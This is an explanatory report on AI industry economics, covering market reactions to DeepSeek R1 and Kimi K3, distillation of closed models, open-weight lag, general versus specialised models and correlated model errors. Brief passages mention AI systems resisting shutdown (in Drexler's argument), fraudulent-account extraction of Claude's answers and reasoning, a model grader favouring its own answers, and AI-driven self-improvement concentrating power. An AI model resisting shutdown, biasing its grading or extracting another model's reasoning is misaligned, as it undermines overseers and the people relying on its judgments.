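*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares how share prices moved around the two releases. R1 was about as good as OpenAI's o1 at maths and science but far cheaper. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1-preview, so a 5,000-token answer cost about 1 cent instead of 30. DeepSeek also said that the computing to train R1's base model cost $5.6 million, while a common estimate for GPT-4 is $79 million.

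Investors worried that AI companies would need far fewer chips than analysts had assumed, and Nvidia's shares fell 17.0%. The company lost almost $600 billion in value in one day, the biggest such loss in American stock market history, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

The $5.6 million figure came mostly from DeepSeek itself, and later analyses questioned it. It also left out earlier research and test runs. If a laboratory spends $5 million on each of nine failed experiments and another $5 million on the run that works, the model costs $50 million, ten times as much as the final run.

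Whether or not DeepSeek's figure was right, demand for chips did not fall. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when using a resource more efficiently increases total use of it. If each answer needs a tenth of the computing but people ask for 20 times as many answers, demand for computing doubles.

Kimi K3 gave investors much less reason to expect lower spending on chips. It cost half as much per token as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but used about twice as many tokens as a typical model. Running a standard set of tests cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $640 with xAI's Grok 4.5. K3 was also the slowest of the six models Taboga compared.

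| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | 20 January 2025 | 16 July 2026 |
| Price per million output tokens | $2.19 | $15 |
| Price of a leading closed model | $60 (o1-preview) | $30 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Days over which Taboga measured share prices | 24–27 January 2025 | 15–17 July 2026 |
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Zhipu | No data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |

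Shares in two other Chinese laboratories, Zhipu and MiniMax, fell the most in July 2026. Until then, Zhipu had the highest-scoring open-weight model, and MiniMax had the only open one that accepted both images and video. K3 outscored Zhipu's model and could also handle images, so both companies now had a strong competitor for the same customers. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop open-weight models but have other large businesses, fell by less than 1.5%.

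Taboga warns that other news may have moved these prices, and he doesn't try to separate its effects from those of the releases. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July 2026, investors were also reassessing chip companies in general, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. But general news can't easily explain why Zhipu fell so much further than Tencent. A bigger problem with the comparison is that Zhipu and MiniMax had no share prices in January 2025, so nobody can tell whether R1 would have hurt them as well.

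### How followers catch up

It often costs less to catch up with a technology than to develop it first. DeepSeek published an account of how it trained R1, which can help competitors skip many failed experiments. Researchers also take what they know to new employers. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and a growing number are staying there to work.

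Training a model to a given standard also takes less computing over time. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, took about a fifth as much computing to train as GPT-4, yet it scores about 20 points higher on Epoch's index of general capability. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about 9% of the training computing, though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. These figures don't include the computing used to generate any answers that a follower collected from someone else's model.

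Collecting such answers is the first step in distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's replies to difficult questions. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from universities to industry, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

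Anthropic says this also happens on a much larger scale. In February 2026 it accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract about 16 million exchanges from Claude, and attributed about 3.4 million of them to Moonshot. No court has ruled on the accusation, and Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train K3. If each answer had 2,000 tokens, at $15 per million tokens, all 16 million would have cost about $480,000, far less than the cost of training a frontier model.

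Distillation has limits, however, especially for long tasks. If the copy departs from what the original model would have done in 1% of steps, the chance of at least one departure is about 10% in a task of ten steps (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and 63% in a task of 100. The copy may then face a situation that none of its examples covered and not know how to recover. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks it attempts itself, so the model gets practice with its own mistakes. Closed laboratories also hide most of their models' intermediate reasoning, which would be the most useful part to copy.

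A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. K3 came second on a test of long business projects, which fits their account better because it would be surprising if Moonshot had only copied answers. The result doesn't show how much distillation helped.

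### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure the lag between open-weight and closed models as the time since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The lag is longer for some skills, at six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

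The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that open-weight models trail frontier models in cybersecurity by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Taken together, the estimates don't show a clear trend, but nearly all are between three and seven months.

A short lag can still leave a large gap in ability. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index when it came out on 20 April 2026. Five months earlier, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5, so K2.6 was at least five months behind. Three days after K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. A customer choosing between K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro would care more about the gap of nearly 8 points than about how long ago Google had reached K2.6's level.

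Test scores may also overstate how good open-weight models are. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models are more robust and more generally useful than open ones with similar scores. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but they think K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming and other tasks that brought Anthropic most of its growth. If they are right, open-weight models have become much stronger commercial rivals since R1, even though the lag in months has hardly changed.

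### How much people use them

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter in mid-2025, at an average of six times the price of open ones. They calculated that customers across the whole market could have saved about $24.8 billion that year by switching whenever an open model was both cheaper and better on tests. Some of this saving may not be real, because customers may have had good reasons not to switch, such as reliability or distrust of foreign models.

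Use of open-weight models then grew quickly, reaching about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025). Chinese open-weight models rose from as little as 1.2% of all tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks. Two DeepSeek models once accounted for more than half of all open-weight use, but by the end of 2025 no single model had more than a quarter.

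Taboga finds that the share held by closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI was 64% in January 2025, 62% a year later and 23% in July 2026. The four laboratories' weekly tokens still nearly tripled in the first half of 2026, but everyone else's grew about 16-fold.

The 80% and the 23% are not directly comparable because the 80% covers all closed models, while the 23% leaves out those from other companies, such as Alibaba's closed Qwen models. Some of the remaining 77% is therefore closed too.

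Token share is also a poor measure of spending share. If the four laboratories' models still cost six times as much per token as the rest, their 23% of tokens would account for about 64% of spending.

Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for running language models. OpenRouter leaves out chat subscriptions, which favour closed models, and open-weight models that people run on their own computers. Its customers can change models by editing a line of code, so they probably respond to low prices faster than a bank that has spent months testing Claude. The fall to 23% is good evidence that developers who can switch easily will do so, but not that closed models have lost most of the market.

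### Who makes money from a free model

Taboga argues that open-weight models shift profits within the AI industry without eliminating them. Customers usually buy a complete service, which needs chips, software that connects the model to other programs, up-to-date information, and a company that takes responsibility if something goes wrong. Publishing a model's parameters provides none of these. Profits should therefore move towards firms with distribution, computing capacity and customers' trust, while firms that sell only access to a model have the most to lose.

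Moonshot's experience with K3 shows why capacity matters. Within days of releasing the model, it had to pause new subscriptions because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted one. Other companies could not yet help meet the demand because Moonshot didn't publish the parameters until 27 July (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). Few customers could have run K3 themselves anyway, because its 2.8 trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fill the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece.

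Once a model's parameters are public, its developer also has to compete with independent hosts. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) covers 29 hosting companies in late 2025, 24 of which offered at least one DeepSeek model. Choosing the best host for each request cut the cost of one Qwen model by 37.8% compared with buying directly from the developer.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that this competition also pushes the hosts' own prices towards the cost of computing. Owning chips is therefore most profitable while chips are scarce.

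Moonshot is trying to keep more of the profit. Its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is free to download, but companies that earn more than $20 million a year by selling access to it need a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

Taboga's main precedent is open-source software, whose code anyone can use and change. When it spread in the 1990s, many established companies feared free substitutes would destroy their profits. But most customers still wanted support and a finished system. Free software also made websites cheaper to build, which increased demand for paid databases and, later, cloud computing. Microsoft, once hostile to the free operating system Linux, now sells Linux services on its cloud. OpenAI, Google and Nvidia have similarly released open-weight models while selling other products.

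The comparison between open-weight models and open-source software is useful but imperfect. Volunteers can improve software a little at a time, while a better model usually needs another expensive training run. As Taboga acknowledges, companies publish open-weight models for strategic reasons, so they can stop. Some software companies lost heavily when free products replaced theirs, even though the industry as a whole did well.

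Some evidence fits Taboga's thesis less well. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has enormous distribution and computing capacity, yet its shares fell 6.5% around K3's release, while a thinly traded contract tied to Anthropic's value fell only 1.8%. Moonshot has far less distribution, but investors recently valued it at about $50 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Geek's *Moonshot представила Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Its annual recurring revenue in June was only $300 million, so that valuation depends heavily on future growth. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

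Trust may also protect American laboratories less than Taboga suggests. A hospital that won't send patient records to Moonshot can contract with an American cloud company to run K3. Its data never reaches China, although the hospital still has to check the model for hidden flaws. The cloud company earns the money, which fits the thesis, but Anthropic and OpenAI lose a customer.

### What could end the catching up

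Companies might stop publishing their best models. Interconnects predicts that Chinese open-weight labs will run into funding problems first, possibly before the end of 2026. Alibaba already keeps some Qwen models closed, and Meta, which used to publish its Llama models, offers Muse Spark only as a service.

Governments might also object to publication on safety grounds, since nobody can recall a published model. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, at about $1,000 per attack. Moonshot responded to such concerns by removing cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training.

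If Moonshot kept its next model closed, it would still compete with OpenAI, but independent hosts would be left selling older models, and customers would lose a cheap alternative. Fewer firms might then sell good models, even if just as many trained them.

American chip controls could slow Chinese laboratories, and the US government announced further restrictions on 16 November 2026. The United States already has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Chinese models have still stayed within months of the frontier. So far, the chip shortage seems to have limited how many customers Chinese companies can serve more than how good their models are.

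Limits on distillation are harder to enforce. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors, but distillation itself is legal. In July, the US Treasury secretary threatened to put offenders on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. By mid-October, the government had not listed any company for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

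A House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April (White, *Eight Days in China*). Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). A separate bill from October calls only for voluntary standards (The Korea Times, *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern*, 2026).

Anthropic has added technical defences, including one that stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to extract Claude's reasoning. But a developer can also buy other people's conversations with Claude, and Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this much harder to stop than direct extraction.

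A laboratory could prevent distillation almost completely by keeping its best model for internal use, because competitors couldn't train on the model's answers. Staff could still leave and take ideas with them. Some commentators suspect that American laboratories already hold finished models in reserve, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3, only days after K3 appeared. Taboga notes that no public evidence confirms this.

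Published estimates of the lag count from the date of release, so they would miss models that a laboratory keeps to itself. If a laboratory finished a model in January and released it in June, a competitor that matched it in October would appear to be four months behind instead of nine. Keeping a model back means giving up revenue that would help to pay for the next one, so it would be worthwhile only if the laboratory gained more from using the model, for example in its own research, than from selling it.

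## BloombergGPT and after: one general model or many specialised ones

Most of the models that OpenAI, Moonshot and their competitors release are general, so the same model can write a wedding speech and check a contract. A company can instead build a model for one field and try to beat the general models there. Bloomberg, which sells financial news and data, tried this in March 2023 with BloombergGPT. If many companies succeeded, people would use a different model for each kind of work, even if only a few makers of general models survived. This section counts models rather than firms.

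### A model built for finance

For *BloombergGPT* (2023), Wu, İrsoy and colleagues combined 363 billion tokens of financial text from 2007 to 2022 with 345 billion tokens of general text. They wanted the model to learn ordinary English as well as the language of finance, where a "haircut" can mean a reduction in the value of a loan's security. The model had 50 billion parameters and did much better on financial tasks than the general models Bloomberg compared it with. *FinGPT* (2023), a paper about an open alternative, puts the cost of training BloombergGPT at $2.67 million.

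OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month. That summer, Li, Chan and colleagues tested it on several financial tasks in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023). They compared it with BloombergGPT, using Bloomberg's published scores because the model was private, and with small models that other researchers had trained for a single task. All scores are out of 100.

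| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small model for that task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether financial news is positive or negative | 86 | 51 | 84 |
| Judge the tone of news and posts about a particular company | 88 | 75 | 87 |
| Classify headlines about commodities | 86 | 82 | 95 |
| Find names in financial agreements | 57 | 61 | 83 |
| Answer a series of questions about company accounts | 76 | 43 | 61 |

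GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on every task except finding names. The small models did better against GPT-4. They were far ahead on headlines and names, and another small model beat it by 56 to 47 at working out how the companies and people in a filing are related. But a small model can depend heavily on its training data. The one that scored 83 at finding names had been trained on similar financial agreements, and it scored only 17 when trained on general text instead.

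Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 won because it was larger. Bloomberg's data was also not very exclusive, since a general laboratory could have collected much of it. More than four fifths of the financial text came from websites, and only 0.7% of all the training text was Bloomberg's own news and analysis. *FinGPT* adds that a financial model goes out of date quickly and is expensive to retrain.

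GPT-4 probably cost about 30 times as much to train as BloombergGPT, if the common estimate of $79 million for GPT-4 is right. But OpenAI could spread that cost over customers in every industry, while Bloomberg had to justify its spending by the model's use in finance alone.

### Medicine and programming

General and specialised models also competed in medicine. Microsoft's *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) reported that GPT-4 beat Google's medical model, Med-PaLM 2, on sets of medical questions once researchers had found good ways to prompt GPT-4.

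A more recent dispute concerns OpenEvidence, an AI assistant for doctors. Its maker estimates that 40% of physicians use it. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues compared such specialised tools with general models in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2025). The version that *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026 covers GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini answered 97.4% of questions from the American medical licensing exam correctly and OpenEvidence 89.6%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. In realistic conversations about health, GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%.

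One reviewer found "fundamental flaws" in the first version, according to the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026). Reviewers also objected that the general models had probably seen the answers in training, and that AI models had done the grading. The researchers then added 100 questions based on ones doctors had asked, and 12 doctors graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. The general models won again. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that OpenEvidence has demanded a retraction and says the researchers had earlier asked for access to its system to build a competitor. The researchers stand by the study and say they followed the journal's disclosure rules.

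Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They showed 149 American doctors pairs of unlabelled answers to questions in their own specialty. Each system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both about −2, and GPT-5.5 −21. OpenEvidence also won on usefulness, completeness and the quality of its sources. But many comparisons were close. Doctors preferred OpenEvidence to Claude on accuracy 38% of the time, and otherwise preferred Claude or saw no difference.

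OpenEvidence supplied most of the questions for this study, ran the survey and paid the doctors, though none of the researchers work for it. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors it contacted completed the survey.

The choice of questions may explain part of the disagreement. Vishwanath and colleagues took their real questions from an organisation's private version of ChatGPT, while Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence. In each study, the kind of tool that doctors had chosen to ask won. Adam Rodman, a physician who uses both, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes tricky cases to a general model. But the choice of questions can't explain all of the disagreement, because OpenEvidence lost on HealthBench, a public test, in the first study and won on questions from it in the second.

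Further training on medical text has had more consistent results. It usually helps, but not enough to beat the best general models. In *Medmarks* (2026), medical versions of open-weight models mostly did better than the general models they were built from, though one lost narrowly to a newer general model on one part of the test. On *LiveMedBench* (2026), which compares 38 models, GPT-5.2 scored 39.2% and the best medical model 25.6%. As *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* points out, these comparisons don't isolate the effect of specialising, because the general models are often also newer and larger.

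Programming offers a cleaner comparison, since OpenAI built both the specialised system and the general one. For a 2024 programming olympiad, it adapted its o1 model and added hand-written strategies for choosing which programs to submit. The system finished in the 49th percentile. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company's next general model, o3, reached the gold medal standard on the same contest without any special strategies. OpenAI ran the later test itself, but the result fits the pattern in finance, where a better general model soon made specialised engineering unnecessary.

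### Where specialised systems still win

Protein structure is the clearest exception. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and the chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) presented a Google DeepMind system that predicts this shape from the order of the amino acids. Its predictions are often nearly as accurate as laboratory experiments that can take months.

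AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists had measured over several decades and placed in a public database. Books and websites describe many of these proteins but rarely give the position of each atom. AlphaFold outputs a set of positions in space, and its designers built facts about geometry into the program. A language model produces one token after another, which is an awkward way to describe a folded chain of thousands of atoms. AlphaFold also needs far fewer parameters because it only predicts structures. It has about 93 million, and Kimi K3 has about 30,000 times as many.

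A general assistant can run AlphaFold as a tool and explain the result, so the two don't have to compete. The user then has one assistant, but a specialised model does the scientific work.

Medical images are a less extreme case. MedGemma is a family of small medical models that Google developed from its general Gemma models. According to *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, MedGemma beat much larger general models on some tasks with medical images, and its smallest version cost 500 times less to run than the most expensive model in the comparison. A group of hospitals that checks 10 million images a year at 5 cents each would pay $500,000, or $1,000 at a five-hundredth of the price.

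Small models also do well at precise, repetitive work, such as matching the words in a doctor's notes to a standard list of medical terms so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" get the same entry. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found that models built for this job were more accurate than general ones, which often invented answers. *PsychiatryBench* found that MedGemma, a medical model, beat nearly all the general models at telling specific disorders apart but fell behind the best of them at planning treatment.

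### Drexler's services and Hanson's lumps

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that advanced AI would consist of many services rather than one general agent. Companies already sold AI this way, with separate systems for translation, speech recognition and web search. Developing a new service is also a series of tasks, such as finding out what people want, building a system and testing it, and AI can gradually take over each of them. Drexler concluded that a collection of services, including services that develop new ones, could eventually do everything people expected from a general agent.

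Drexler thought a service could know about things outside its own job. A translation system might need to know chemistry, history and psychology to translate well, but it would still just take in a text, return a translation and stop. It would have no reason to gather money or resist being switched off, because neither would improve the translation it was working on. Drexler also wanted to keep the systems that develop AI separate from the ones people use, so that engineers could test a finished product and know it would not keep changing itself.

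The economist Robin Hanson discussed this proposal in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019). He had already argued, against the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that innovation usually comes in many small pieces, so one system is unlikely to leap ahead of all the others. Drexler's argument is instead about whether tasks come in small pieces. A group of tasks forms a lump if one system can do them together much more efficiently than separate systems could.

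Hanson compares AI services to firms. Most firms stayed far smaller than the single giant company that Marx expected in each industry, because they buy what others can make better. A bakery, for example, buys its flour and its van but mixes its own dough. Firms tend to keep work in-house when it needs close coordination with their main business or is hard to write a contract for. Hanson expects AI to follow similar rules and have many separate parts.

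The critics he quotes think that AI tasks are harder to divide. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, noted that a single system trained on a whole problem had often beaten one that engineers had divided into parts. He expected services to come first and a general agent to outperform them later. Another critic argued that if many services need similar abilities, combining them will be more efficient. Peter McCluskey worried that if people had to approve every step in a search for a cancer cure, a single agent might find the cure hours or months earlier. He knew of no realistic case where such a delay would give people a strong reason to use an agent, but he thought this one came uncomfortably close.

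The evidence since 2019 supports the critics on language tasks. Writing, translating, programming and answering medical questions turned out to need many of the same abilities, so a model that learns one has learned much of what it needs for the others. Hardly anybody predicted how much these tasks would overlap. The overlap did not extend to predicting protein structure or, at least in 2023, to finding names in financial agreements.

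### What a general model saves

How general a model is matters because it determines how many tasks can share its training cost. Suppose building an AI from scratch costs $1 trillion for each task, while a general model costs $999 billion to build and another $1 billion to adapt to each task. For one task, both approaches cost $1 trillion. For two tasks, separate models cost $2 trillion and the general model costs $1.001 trillion.

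The number of tasks at which the two approaches cost the same depends on three amounts. Let S be the cost of a separate model for one task, G the cost of the general model and a the cost of adapting it to one task. For n tasks:

separate models = n·S

general model = G + n·a

The general model is cheaper when

n > G / (S − a)

as long as S is greater than a. If adapting the general model costs as much as building a separate one, the general model never pays for itself.

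| Separate model (S) | General model (G) | Adaptation (a) | Tasks at which the costs are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 billion | $999 billion | $1 billion | 1 |
| $100 billion | $999 billion | $1 billion | About 10 |
| $10 billion | $999 billion | $1 billion | 111 |
| $10 billion | $999 billion | $9 billion | 999 |
| $1 billion | $999 billion | $1 billion | Never |

The first row is an extreme case because the general model costs slightly less than a separate model for a single task. Using the estimates for GPT-4 and BloombergGPT, G is $79 million and S is $2.67 million. If adaptation cost nothing, a general model would be cheaper once it replaced separate models in 30 fields. GPT-4 was useful in far more than 30, and it was better than BloombergGPT at most of the financial tasks.

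The formula leaves out the cost of running the models, which can reverse the result. In the third row, suppose people use the AI a trillion times for each task. If the general model costs half a cent more per use than a specialised one, it adds $5 billion to the cost of each task. The advantage of adapting the general model instead of building a separate one then falls from $9 billion to $4 billion per task, and the break-even point rises from 111 tasks to about 250. If the general model costs 0.9 cents more per use, the advantage disappears.

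But a company that wants a cheap specialised model can adapt a general model and then compress it, or train a smaller model on its answers, instead of starting from scratch. Either method keeps most of the savings in training and running costs. Google built MedGemma in a similar way, starting from a small general model. Many specialised models could therefore still depend on a few general ones.

These costs also affect how suddenly AI could replace human work. If each task needs its own $1 trillion model, every trillion dollars automates one more task. With a general model, the first trillion also automates only one task, but the next automates 1,000. If the costs are like this, Hanson's view that AI will come in small pieces looks much weaker. But general ability has also come in steps. GPT-3 could do a few useful jobs and GPT-4 could do more, so the change may be less abrupt than the example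 suggests.

None of this implies that there will be only one general model. In the example, separate models for 1,000 tasks would cost $1,000 trillion, while ten competing laboratories could each build a general model and adapt it to all 1,000 tasks for a total of about $20 trillion. The saving comes from using one model for many tasks, so most of it remains even if ten companies duplicate the work.

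### The case for keeping systems narrow

*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) calls a system general if outsiders can ask it to do many different things. It acknowledges a strong statistical argument for learning from many subjects at once. According to a result called Stein's paradox, estimating three or more quantities using all the data together can reduce the total expected error, even if the quantities are unrelated. Similarly, a film service makes better suggestions if it learns from all its customers.

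They then raise two objections. The first is that learning from everything takes more computing, which the statistical result leaves out. The second is that the data may not be safe. A system that combines many sources can connect facts about a person that were harmless when separate. An attacker can also plant false material in one source and affect every use of the model.

Size can also make a failure spread further. In 2023, hackers broke into Microsoft's online email service, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that closely connected services like Microsoft's can endanger customers who use only some of them. Similarly, if one general AI model wrote contracts, approved loans and answered patients' questions, a flaw in it could affect all three at once.

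Narrow systems are also easier to test. A bank can check a model that sorts complaints into ten categories against thousands of past complaints, but it can't list everything customers might ask a general assistant to do. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) adds that engineers can fix one specialised model without damaging the others, while a change that improves a general model's legal answers might make its medical answers worse. Several of these researchers work at Martian, which sells software for choosing among models.

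They also appeal to the theory of comparative advantage from the economics of trade. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary should still hire the secretary, because typing takes time away from her legal work. The comparison works less well for software, because a laboratory can copy its best model and have one copy do the legal work while another types. It needs a weaker model only if chips are scarce or expensive enough for the saving to matter. Cost is therefore a better argument for small models than differences in ability.

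*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, an online essay, extends this reasoning. It argues that people specialise and trade because they can't merge their minds, while AI systems could share what they learn by copying parameters. New specialised models would keep appearing, but the next general model would absorb whatever made them better.

Readers of the essay replied that a model also needs information about its particular job, such as a company's private documents and its customers' preferences. Two copies of Claude that work for rival banks have the same parameters but different information, which the banks would not want them to share. If models could keep learning from their work, the copies might become so different that they could no longer exchange skills easily. There could then be a very large number of agents, even though they all started as one model.

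In *Does one large model rule them all?*, Raghu, Schmidt and Zaharia expected private information to favour specialised systems in the most valuable kinds of work. They thought companies would refuse to hand over their best data and would build their own AI, while general models handled the many small jobs that nobody had time to design a system for. BloombergGPT tested this idea and showed that valuable data doesn't guarantee a better model. A company can also let a general model look up its documents as needed, without training the model on them or giving up control of them.

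### One product with many models behind it

Programming was one of the valuable kinds of work in Raghu and colleagues' forecast. Programmers did adopt specialised products such as Cursor, but these mostly ran on general models. Many AI products now combine general and specialised parts in one of four ways:

- A company can fine-tune a general model, which means training it a little more on examples from one job. An insurer might use 5,000 past claims to teach a model its own categories.
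- It can give routine steps to a small model. A small one might sort incoming emails, for instance, while a large one writes the difficult replies.
- It can use a router, a program that looks at each request and chooses a model for it.
- It can set up a team of agents, in which one divides up a project, others do the parts and another checks the result.

Routers can save a lot of money. Suppose a large model costs 2 cents per request and a small one 0.1 cents, and the small model can handle 80% of requests. If the router always chooses correctly, the average cost is 0.48 cents instead of 2. Routers sometimes choose wrongly, because a short question such as "Is this mole dangerous?" can be hard. Quirke and colleagues want independent judges, which are models that grade the answers of other models, to help routers learn which model suits which request.

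In all four designs, the user may see only one product. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began to choose automatically between a fast model and a slower one that reasons for longer. A person who asks for a recipe and then for help with a tax return may get answers from two models under the same name. The reverse happens when legal assistants with different brand names all send their questions to the same general model.

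Teams of agents can be similarly misleading, since ten agents researching a company may be ten copies of one model with different instructions. They can work faster than one copy, but they are likely to miss the same things. Dividing the work also creates new mistakes, because an agent may leave out something that the next one needs. If this happens in 2% of handovers, a project with ten handovers has about an 18% chance of losing something important (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Hanson's rule about firms applies here too, so work that needs close coordination is often better left with one agent.

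### How different the models are

Judges, routers and teams of agents help most when the models make different mistakes. Quirke and colleagues cite Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If all three make the same errors, the majority is right only 80% of the time.

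Algorithmic monoculture can therefore arise even when institutions use different models, if their outputs are similar enough. Kleinberg and Raghavan analysed the case in which institutions share one algorithm.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured this agreement across more than 350 models, using two public sets of test results and a task in which models screened CVs. On one of the tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options and each model picks a wrong one at random, they will match a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, tended to make more similar errors. So did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

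Test questions have right answers, so good models ought to agree on most of them. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied requests that have many good answers, such as requests for story ideas, and collected 26,000 of them from real conversations with chatbots. In one experiment, they asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers described time as a river or, less often, as a weaver. The models came from several companies and varied greatly in size.

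AI laboratories train their models on much of the same web text and use similar methods to make them helpful. Some also train on other models' answers, a method called distillation, which would pass on habits along with abilities. Specialising a model doesn't necessarily remove the habits it shares with other models. If a general model misreads a certain kind of clause, fifty legal products built on it will probably misread it too, unless someone corrects the mistake.

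The models still differ in ways that users notice. In the study by Feng and colleagues, GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and doctors rated it well below Claude and Gemini. When the three general models graded the same answers as the doctors, all three generally agreed with them that OpenEvidence was best, but they ranked the other systems differently, partly because GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. Average agreement with the doctors' rankings was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones.

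A panel of all three averaged −0.07, worse than Gemini alone. These figures are rough because there were only four systems to rank, but they show that models can disagree and still not make a useful panel. Condorcet's result holds only when judges are usually right as well as independent.

Someone who wants an independent second opinion from AI should therefore look at how a model was trained, since its name is little help. A hospital that already uses one general model to read scans would probably gain more from adding a small model trained on medical images than from adding another general model, because a model trained on different data is more likely to make different mistakes.

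## Self-improving AI: whether a small lead could become total

In the cases so far, people did most of the work of improving the product. Google could hire better engineers than AltaVista, but its search engine did not design the next one. If AI takes over AI research, the laboratory with the best model will also have the best researchers, and they will build an even better model. The laboratory's lead might then grow until nobody could catch up. The number of firms selling AI might no longer matter much, so this section counts independent agents, meaning the projects or AI systems that hold power.

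### Why market history may not apply

The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement. It could involve people, AI agents, automated tests and data centres, and doesn't require one program to rewrite its own code, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. The improvements from one cycle only have to help produce those of the next. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a stricter test. Each system must help build a successor that can make a similar improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and this must continue over a series of systems.

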